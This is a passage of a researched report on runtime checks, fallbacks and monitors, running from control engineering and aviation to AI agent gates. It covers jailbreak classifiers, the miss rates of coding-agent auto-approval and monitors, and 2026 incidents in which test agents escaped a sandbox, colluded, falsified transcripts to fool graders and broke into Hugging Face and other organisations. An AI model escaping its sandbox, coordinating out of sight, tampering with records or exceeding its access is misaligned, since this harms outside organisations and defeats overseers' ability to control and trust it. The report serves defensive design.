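A gate could release an answer only when all 15 models agree, instead of following the majority. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so this gate would have passed a wrong answer on at most 1.6 per cent of them. It would also have blocked many correct answers, because one weak model is enough to block an answer. The 1.6 per cent limit applies only to those questions. An agent that chose what to submit, or kept rewording a message until every checker approved it, could get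 errors past the gate much more often.

### When a weaker checker is enough

Companies often want the checker to be smaller than the agent, because a smaller checker is cheaper to run and they have better reason to trust it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that if certain cryptographic puzzles take as long to solve as cryptographers believe, then for some language models, no filter with substantially less computing time than the model can reliably distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This objection to outside filters also applies to smaller checkers.

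The theorem proves that such models and prompts can exist, but it doesn't show how often a small filter will fail in ordinary use. It still gives strong reason to doubt any claim that a weak, general-purpose filter's error rate holds for everything an agent might read or write.

The usual reply is that a checker only needs to be capable enough for its own job, which may be much easier than the agent's. For example, checking that an email address is on a list takes the same few instructions however capable the writer of the email is. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that conventional software can check the solutions to some tasks that only AI can solve.

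A company can extend this approach by redesigning the job so that a simple check covers more of it. Suppose the finance agent sends payment reminders by choosing one of 16 standard wordings, and ordinary software fills in the customer's own balance and address. A short program can then check the whole message. The agent could still try to send a secret through its choice of wording, but each choice carries at most four bits of information. It would need 17 reminders to send a 20-digit account number, not counting anything it might convey through timing or the choice of customers. The drawback is that the company loses nearly all of the agent's ability to write.

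The reply is weaker when the check requires judgement. A small model might reliably notice a customer's name in an email but miss a description that only someone in the trade would recognise. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it would also raise false alarms about good work it couldn't have done itself. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable" than the systems they monitor. A weaker model might meet that standard on a narrow task, but it has to be tested against an agent that adapts to the checker, and the rates companies measure in service don't always come from such a test.

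If the company needs both kinds of check, it can put a verified address rule last and use the AI filter only to hold back messages that the rule would allow. Then, if the filter makes a mistake, a record still can't go to an address that isn't on the list. It could still go to an approved accountant who works for a different customer.

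## Safe fallbacks and time to act

A checker that detects a bad action prevents harm only if the system can then do something safe in time. A system can easily hold back an email while the checker runs, but a car keeps moving. Control engineers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and their solution still requires them to prove a lot in advance before they can rely on an unproved component.

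### The Simplex architecture

Simplex began as a way to change a machine's software without stopping the machine. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in making semiconductors.

A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved that it is safe. The backup is a simpler controller that performs less well but that engineers have proved can keep the machine safe. A switch monitors the machine's state and transfers control to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it.

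*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with an example in which engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that they can. The fast program can access the list only through a small verified module, which lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. When the program finishes, the module goes through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does. Unlike a certificate checker on its own, this arrangement also guarantees an answer.

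A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no test of whether it is the right command. Sha argues that the switch doesn't need one. It can let a command through, even a poor one, if the simple controller could still keep the machine stable afterwards. Sha cites the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is complex, and its secondary controller is based on control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

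### The recoverable region

A system that hasn't broken any rule may already be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. No brakes could stop it in time. The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the fallback, if it took over now, would keep the system within its specification from then on. The switch has to act before the system leaves this region, usually well before anything has gone wrong.

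For a car approaching an obstacle, the boundary of the region follows from school physics. Let v be the speed, τ the delay before the brakes take effect and a the braking deceleration. The car needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², it travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, or 50 metres in all.

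A switch set to act at 50 metres may still act too late, because it doesn't check the distance continuously. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car moves 2 metres between checks. A car 51 metres away at one check will be 49 metres away at the next, and can no longer stop in time. So the switch must be set to act at 52 metres.

That figure assumes the car keeps a steady speed until it brakes, but an unproved controller might be accelerating hard. If it could add 3 m/s² throughout the 0.6 seconds before the brakes take effect, the car would cover about 12.5 metres and reach 21.8 metres per second. It would then need another 47.5 metres to stop, so the switch would have to act at about 60 metres. An engineer can drop this allowance only by limiting what the controller can do, for example with a separate device that prevents acceleration near obstacles.

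The fallback's performance matters even more. On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 m/s². A switch working as designed, but on the false assumption that the road has more grip, would still act at 52 metres. The car would then have 42 metres in which to brake when it needed 100, and would hit the obstacle at about 15 m/s.

Few systems have a formula this simple. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, describes the usual method for control systems that engineers can approximate with linear equations. They look for a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the system's state that falls steadily while the simple controller is in charge, like the height of a marble settling in a bowl. A system that starts in the region below a certain value therefore stays there. Engineers find the largest such region that fits inside the system's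 limits, and the switch hands control to the simple controller at the region's edge. For some chemical processes nobody has a precise enough model, so engineers may have to map the region by experiment.

The alternative is to calculate during the run. Before allowing a command, the switch simulates what would happen if the command took effect and the fallback then took over. It allows the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends somewhere known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that this is often the only practical method for complex systems. It also works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

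### Runtime assurance in aviation

In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for bounding the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions. It was based on Simplex, but a 2021 revision allowed other designs. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, says the standard's goal is to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration that, with suitable monitors in place, a maker can keep changing the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. Wan and colleagues analysed the same hope for gates in general.

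Regulators have since moved in this direction but have not finished their rules. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) survey guidance from American and European aviation authorities and a joint industry standard still in development. They find that all of these sources place a learned component behind an independently designed monitor. Their company builds systems on this pattern, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

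The best-known runtime safety system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against failures by the pilot rather than by unproved software. It has flown on the US Air Force's F-16s since 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

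In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, but the manufacturer's seems to be from about 2019, so the true number may now be higher.

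Hobbs and colleagues report that "prevent collisions" came third among the system's requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The designers judged that in these cases the fallback could itself cause an accident or would interfere with normal flying, so the pilot flies without its protection.

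The requirement not to interfere also determined when the system acts. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. From this, engineers decided that a recovery counts as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Earlier recoveries would be safer if pilots left the system on, but one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

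Cofer describes a test in which the manufacturer Collins Aerospace used a neural network to steer an aircraft along runways and taxiways. The network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using camera images. Separate monitors estimated the same distance using satellite navigation, conventional image processing and motion sensors, and a selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. If the aircraft seemed likely to stray too far, the system ordered it to slow down or halt. To provoke failures, the engineers trained the network only on images taken in the morning and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. A few demonstrations like this show that the arrangement can work, but they don't establish how often it fails.

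*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) goes further by not requiring a proof of the fallback controller. At every step, the unproved fallback proposes a complete plan that begins with the main controller's next command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside or aircraft circling on separate paths. The switch checks the plan by simulation. If the plan is safe, the switch stores it and carries out the first command. If not, or if the check takes too long, the switch continues with the last plan it approved.

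The proof of safety is that the system starts with a safe plan and the switch only ever replaces one safe plan with another, so there is always a safe plan to follow. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle under the control of neural networks, two aircraft collided without the switch. With the switch, all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

In all three systems, engineers still had to establish a good deal in advance:

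| System | Unproved part | What the system checks during the run | What engineers establish beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | The pilot | Whether the predicted recovery path meets the terrain | The recovery manoeuvre, the terrain map and the conditions that disable the system |
| Collins taxiing test | The neural network | Distance from the centreline | The selector and the logic for slowing and halting, both with proofs, and the monitors' algorithms |
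| Black-Box Simplex | Both controllers | Each new backup plan | The switch, the model of the system and the first safe plan |

Some of this evidence comes from tests rather than proofs, such as the flight tests of Auto GCAS. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Engineers must also verify that the complex component can't corrupt or delay the simple one, as with de Niz's drone enforcer. Sha adds that the simple component must work correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

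Hobbs and colleagues expect runtime assurance to increase confidence in a system's safety, but not to replace "having some level of confidence in the safety of a primary controller". An F-16 pilot has years of training and rarely needs rescuing. A controller that constantly drove the aircraft to the edge of its recoverable region would rely far more on the fallback, and would expose any weakness in the fallback much sooner.

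### When the fallback does the damage

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch on 4 June 1996. The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's position and motion. Both ran the same software, taken from Ariane 4. Part of it tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in a format with a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number didn't fit.

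The software detected this error, reported the failure and shut down the unit's processor, as its specification required. The rocket's main computer should then have switched to the backup unit, but the backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit. The rocket turned so sharply that it began to break apart, and then it self-destructed.

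The board attributed this response to a culture in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware faults. If a chip fails at random, the other unit is probably still working, so shutting down the faulty one is sensible. But a software fault is in both units, and shutting down both leaves the rocket with no guidance. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off, so the units could have ignored the error and kept running. The board recommended that such sensors should never stop sending their best estimate.

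Ariane 5 therefore met part of the fifth condition, since it had a fallback and switched to it quickly. But there was no reason to think the fallback would survive the problem that had triggered it. Replacing a misbehaving AI agent with a second copy of the same model has the same weakness, because whatever made the first copy misbehave is likely to affect the second.

A fallback can also change the behaviour it is meant to contain. On 4 January 2016, China's stock exchanges began trading under a rule that would halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. Falling prices triggered both halts that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed after about 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the rule had created a "magnet effect", in which investors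 hurried to sell as prices neared the limit because they feared being unable to sell later.

Prices were falling for other reasons too, including worries about China's currency, so nobody can say exactly how much the rule added to the fall. But the gap between its two limits was unusually small. American exchanges halt trading when the market falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent. In March 2020 the market reached the first limit four times but never the second. The comparison is loose because the two markets and crises were very different.

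Investors reacted to the halt, whereas the obstacle in the car's path did not react to the brakes. An AI agent could also react to its limits. If it learns that a gate will stop all payments once the day's total reaches £50,000, it may rush the large ones through first. A company would need to test its fallback with an agent that knows about it.

### Stopping an AI agent

For an office agent, the simplest fallback is to do nothing. If a gate blocks an action before it takes effect, there is nothing to recover from. This is the main advantage of blocking actions over reviewing them afterwards, since a reviewer who finds a bad action can help only if someone can still undo it.

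Review afterwards has its own version of the stopping distance. It works if

time to notice + time to decide + time to repair < time until the harm is permanent.

Suppose the finance agent corrupts the company's accounts and the company keeps backups for 30 days. A weekly review leaves enough time to decide what to do and restore the data, if each takes a day, but a quarterly audit could come after the last clean backup has been deleted. The agent's speed matters as well. If it changes 200 entries an hour and somebody checks its work at the end of an eight-hour day, it could make 1,600 bad changes before anyone noticed. Correcting them by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 53 hours.

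So the company has to sort the agent's actions by whether it can undo them:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | When a check has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Yes | Any time before someone uses the draft |
| Change an entry in the accounts | Yes, while a backup exists and nobody has relied on the wrong figure | Before the backup expires or the figures go out |
| Pay a supplier | Sometimes, if the bank or the supplier cooperates | Before payment, at least for large sums |
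| Email a customer's record to a stranger | No | Before sending |
| Delete the only copy of a file | No | Before deletion |

An action's place in the table depends on the circumstances as much as on the action itself. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a good backup, but disastrous if the agent deleted the backup an hour earlier. A checker that evaluates each action separately would treat the two deletions alike. The company can also move actions up the table by making them easier to undo. If the mail server holds every message for ten minutes before sending it, the company can cancel it during that time. Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS does much the same for an agent's changes to files.

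When a gate stops an agent halfway through a task, the halt can itself do harm, depending on the order of the agent's steps. Suppose the agent is moving customer records to a new system by deleting each batch from the old system and then writing it to the new one. A halt between the two steps loses a batch. If the agent instead copies each batch, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, a halt at any point leaves every record in at least one system.

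Database designers have dealt with this for decades. A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For work that takes too long to run as one transaction, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed *sagas* in 1987. A saga is a sequence of smaller transactions, most of which have a compensating transaction, such as cancelling a booking. If the work stops partway, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps it has completed. This gives an agent something close to a recoverable region, provided that a gate blocks any step that has no compensating transaction unless someone has approved it. But compensation isn't always complete. Cancelling a booking may incur a fee, and correcting a misleading email doesn't make the recipient forget it.

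Some jobs have no safe moment to stop. An agent that has opened a firewall for maintenance leaves the network exposed if a gate halts it before it can close the firewall again. An agent that watches a hospital's alarms does harm by stopping. These jobs need a fallback that continues the essential work, as the simple controller does in Simplex. Grosvenor and colleagues apply that pattern to AI agents in engineering. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physical simulations or similar algorithms make the final decision. This is possible because engineers already had trustworthy simulations. Nobody has an equally trustworthy simple program for handling a company's correspondence, so for most office agents the only fallback that can continue the work is a person.

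Human review takes time. If the finance agent sends 10,000 emails a day and the gate refers 1 per cent of them to a reviewer, the reviewer has 100 to judge, which takes more than eight hours at five minutes each. Any increase in the agent's output or in the false alarm rate will then create a backlog, and a reviewer under pressure may start to approve messages without reading them. The fallback would then no longer work in time, even though the gate was still referring the right messages.

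A partial response can help. Cofer's taxiing system could slow the aircraft as well as halt it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoided unnecessary stops on the runway, which are themselves hazardous. A company could limit a suspect agent to a few actions an hour, or withdraw its permission to make payments but let it keep reading files. Someone must also decide when to restore the agent's full powers. If they are restored as soon as the immediate danger has passed, the agent may well repeat the action that caused the trouble.

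### When continuing correction is enough

If a company could undo all of an agent's mistakes, it might not need to prevent any of them. It could watch the agent, correct its mistakes and retrain it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the conditions for this in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation *low-stakes* if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and care instead about their average quality over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training quickly or to seize control from people, since either would end the correction.

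The formal version uses three quantities. The stake ρ is the most that any single decision can cost, assuming that every later decision is a good one. The delay k is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining can take account of a mistake. T is the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an AI that always does what people want, to be at most about

ρ × k × √T.

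Suppose each of the finance agent's decisions can cost at most £1, and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million decisions would be at most £100,000, or 10 pence per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the total could rise to £1 million, or a penny per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps learning from the cases it meets, so nobody has to anticipate the difficult ones. But if one decision could cost £10 million, the guarantee would be useless, because it would allow a loss of a trillion pounds over the first million decisions.

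Christiano's argument is the alignment-theory counterpart of replacing design-time proof with runtime checks. It needs a component that improves when people retrain it, whereas Wan and colleagues' bound on violations for a gate holds for any component, including a hostile one. The mathematics behind Christiano's argument covers a simple class of learning problems that doesn't include neural networks, and he offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

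The argument also assumes that people have a good way to score decisions. Christiano thinks finding one is the main difficulty, and he introduced the low-stakes setting to study that problem separately, not to claim that the real world is low-stakes. A commenter on the post later judged that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, but didn't expect anything close to a formal proof. That judgment looks premature for work that experts find hard to score, such as the research proposals in *TASTE*.

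One objection is that many small decisions can add up to a large and permanent loss. *low vs high stakes alignment*, an informal note on a personal website, describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if 100 preconditions are all met, each of them harmless alone. The note leaves open whether this counts as a high-stakes failure.

Christiano's definition seems to settle the question because it measures each decision on the assumption that all later ones are good. By that measure, the first 99 steps do no harm and the hundredth does all of it, so the situation was never low-stakes. The theorem still holds, but the definition doesn't help a reviewer who has looked at 99 harmless steps and reasonably concluded that the agent's decisions don't matter much. For example, if the agent gains one new permission a week, each for a good reason, the request that finally allows it to both create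 a supplier and pay that supplier looks the same as the earlier requests.

The loss may also build up evenly. If 1,000 slightly generous credit decisions would each cost the company 0.1 per cent of its capital, no single one matters. But the company could lose 10 per cent of its capital before its first correction took effect if retraining were delayed by 100 decisions, and all of it if the delay were 1,000. A company therefore can't call an agent's work low-stakes without also knowing how quickly it can correct the agent.

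A gate can prevent some of this by keeping a running total, as long as someone knows which quantity to count. For example, it can enforce the safety property "Credit granted this month must not exceed £200,000." The company could also require advance approval for anything irreversible, and leave the remaining decisions to review and retraining. The gate would then make the situation low-stakes, so the company wouldn't have to assume that it is.

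Retraining can't correct a decision that no one recognises as bad, and Christiano worries about such cases. Things could "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand, Christiano writes, even in a world with so many safeguards that no large change could happen quickly.

A loss of this kind could affect the fallback itself. Suppose the finance company gradually hands its correspondence to the agent and doesn't replace departing staff who used to write it. Each step is easy to reverse when the company takes it. But after three years, there may be nobody left who can do the work by hand, and switching off the agent would then no longer be a safe response to an alarm.

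## How runtime checks have performed on deployed AI

AI companies have published measurements of the checks on their own products since early 2025, and in 2026 several of them disclosed serious incidents. These measurements and incidents show how far deployed checks meet the five conditions for replacing a proof: the property must be enforceable, the component must be unable to bypass the check, the checker must have enough information, its error rate must hold for whatever the component submits, and a safe fallback must be available in time. Most of the figures come from the companies that built the checks, so the few outside tests are important.

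### Screening what a chatbot writes

A *classifier* is a model that sorts text into categories, and a company can use one to block some of a chatbot's prompts or replies. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, aimed mainly at questions about chemical and biological weapons. One reads each prompt. The other reads the reply as the chatbot produces it and can cut it off partway. To train them, Anthropic's researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples from it.

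Anthropic designed its constitutional classifiers mainly to stop the *universal jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype without finding one, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. Anthropic then tried a revised version on 10,000 machine-written attacks, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The chatbot refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless questions, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. When the company offered rewards for breaking the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

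These drawbacks limited where the system could be used, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents its successor. The earlier classifiers examined each reply by itself, so they could miss harm that was apparent only from the rest of the conversation. The new ones judge a reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system refuses 0.05 per cent of production traffic and needs a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' own baseline. That baseline was a single classifier reading whole exchanges, so the saving compared with the 2025 version may be different.

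The no-bypass and fallback conditions are fairly easy to meet here, because every prompt and reply passes through the company's servers and a refusal rarely does much harm. The property is harder to specify. No exact test defines serious help with a weapon, so the training examples have to serve as the specification. The evidence for the error rate is more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the new system, which the paper describes as showing strong protection. Anderson objected to tiger teams in 1972 because one team's failure to break in doesn't show that nobody can, and that objection still applies.

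### Replacing the person who clicks "approve"

A coding agent writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, where a mistake can delete files or publish secrets. Until 2026, the usual safeguard was the user's approval, which Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex requested before running commands that might do damage. Users nearly always agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93 per cent, and Anthropic later reported 97 per cent.

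Users also bypassed the permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules let the agent run essentially any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits inside OpenAI, including a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without restrictions.

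Both companies have replaced the person with a second AI model. Claude Code's *auto mode* lets some actions through unchecked, such as reading files or editing files in the project folder, where the user can usually reverse a change. Most other actions go to a classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking, and reasons at length only about actions the quick answer would block. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the contents because they might include planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, restoring both made the classifier worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

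Codex's *auto-review* relies more on conventional software, which confines the agent to a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain folders but can't reach the internet. Only requests to go outside the sandbox need review, and a separate agent handles these instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The user would previously have had to review the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four of the refusals the original agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

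The developers measured how often these checks miss bad actions on several different test sets:

| Check | Bad actions in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a study | 11% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by an outside firm, after improvements | 7% |
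| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three main types | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | Hard cases from a set called MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

The last figure is a rate per run rather than per action, and a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. The prompt injection figure rises to 9.8 per cent when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, although Trębacz and colleagues think many of those misses were too minor to matter.

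Auto mode's worst result in the table was on real cases. There are few of these, because an agent has to try something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice. Auto mode missed about 9 of 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, it might take a request to clean up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Like the smaller AI judges in Ray's experiment, the classifier had the information it needed but used it badly.

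With both stages running, the false alarm rate was 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of those actions, but it missed only 6.6 per cent of the real bad actions. Anthropic added the slower stage, accepting more than twice as many misses to avoid about 95 per cent of the false alarms. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system made a similar choice.

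OpenAI's nearest equivalent figure is the 0.9 per cent of user-approved requests that auto-review refused. This probably overstates the false alarm rate, because users approve requests so readily that some of the refusals may have been correct.

### Comparisons with the old check and an outside test

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5 per cent.

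On these figures, keeping both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. That is about 5 per cent, well below the testers' overall rate, so they seem to have done worst on the commands where a second opinion was most needed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so some of the difference may come from differences between the two groups of users. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

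An outside stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave a much less favourable result. The testers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, varying how specific each one was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode allowed 115 (81 per cent) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It also blocked about 20 per cent of the acceptable actions.

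Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions in the test never reached the classifier, because auto mode automatically allows actions of their types. Among those that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70 per cent. The test used an early version and concentrated on ambiguous requests, where Anthropic had already found the classifier to be weakest. It shows that the 17 per cent figure can't be applied to a different mix of requests, but it doesn't show that auto mode misses most bad actions in ordinary use.

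### Nine real alarms among five thousand

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are bad. A checker that misses 10 per cent of bad actions catches nine. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless actions, it raises about 5,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 560 is real.

In general, if b is the share of actions that are bad, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

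b(1 − m) ÷ [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

When bad actions are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more to the reviewers than the miss rate. Catching every bad action would add one real alarm a day, while cutting false alarms by 90% would remove 4,500 a day. About one alarm in 57 would then be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, hundreds of times lower than the rates measured for auto mode and auto-review.

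If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would need about 52 people working eight-hour days, and they would almost never find anything. The old permission requests were an extreme case of this problem. Nearly all concerned harmless commands, so people got into the habit of clicking "approve".

A gate can avoid much of this burden if the agent handles the false alarms. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. This also limits how many chances the agent has to get a harmful action past the gate by retrying, a risk that a per-action miss rate doesn't capture.

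Checks made after the event still depend on people. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use internally. AI monitors read the agents' transcripts, and human reviewers judge whatever the monitors flag. A company can add a slower AI stage between the monitors and the reviewers, as auto mode does, but each extra stage can also dismiss some of the nine real alarms.

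The rarity of bad actions also makes a monitor's miss rate hard to measure. With ten bad actions in a million, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a one-in-ten chance of containing any. Developers therefore test monitors on synthetic attacks. The result depends heavily on who writes the attacks and how, so developers acting in good faith could publish very different miss rates for the same monitor. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the same monitor missed anywhere from 0.2 to 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

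### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities, and it relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. But agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service they needed for installing software. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

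The agents were also supposed to work in isolation from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the same service. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how to fool the program that scored their tests. Many had impossible tasks, which put unusual pressure on the sandbox. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

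OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack:

- **Late May.** An internal team observed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** After the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and added protections, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
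- **8 to 13 July.** Agents got out by another route and attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed a break-in on 16 July.
- **19 July.** A new alarm led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected its own agents with the break-in.

The shared service broke the no-bypass condition, and the fallback also failed. The June alarm was correct and came about two weeks before the break-in, but the people who received it let the test continue. According to OpenAI, the incident-response leaders did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was.

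The accounts differ on whether the monitors' evidence was reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, because they believed the scoring program would read them. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both could be true if they concern different copies of the record or different runs. A checker that relies on a record the component can edit no longer meets the condition of having enough information.

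OpenAI has since added independent layers of isolation and extended its monitoring of the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes as it works. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the burden was to show that an alarm was real. The company is also building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

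The company also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The company made these findings itself, after it already understood the incident. Earlier detection would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

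OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each one, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test. The test environment had an open internet connection, so the models did not have to bypass any barrier to get online. Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had both believed there was no connection, and the models were told the same in their instructions.

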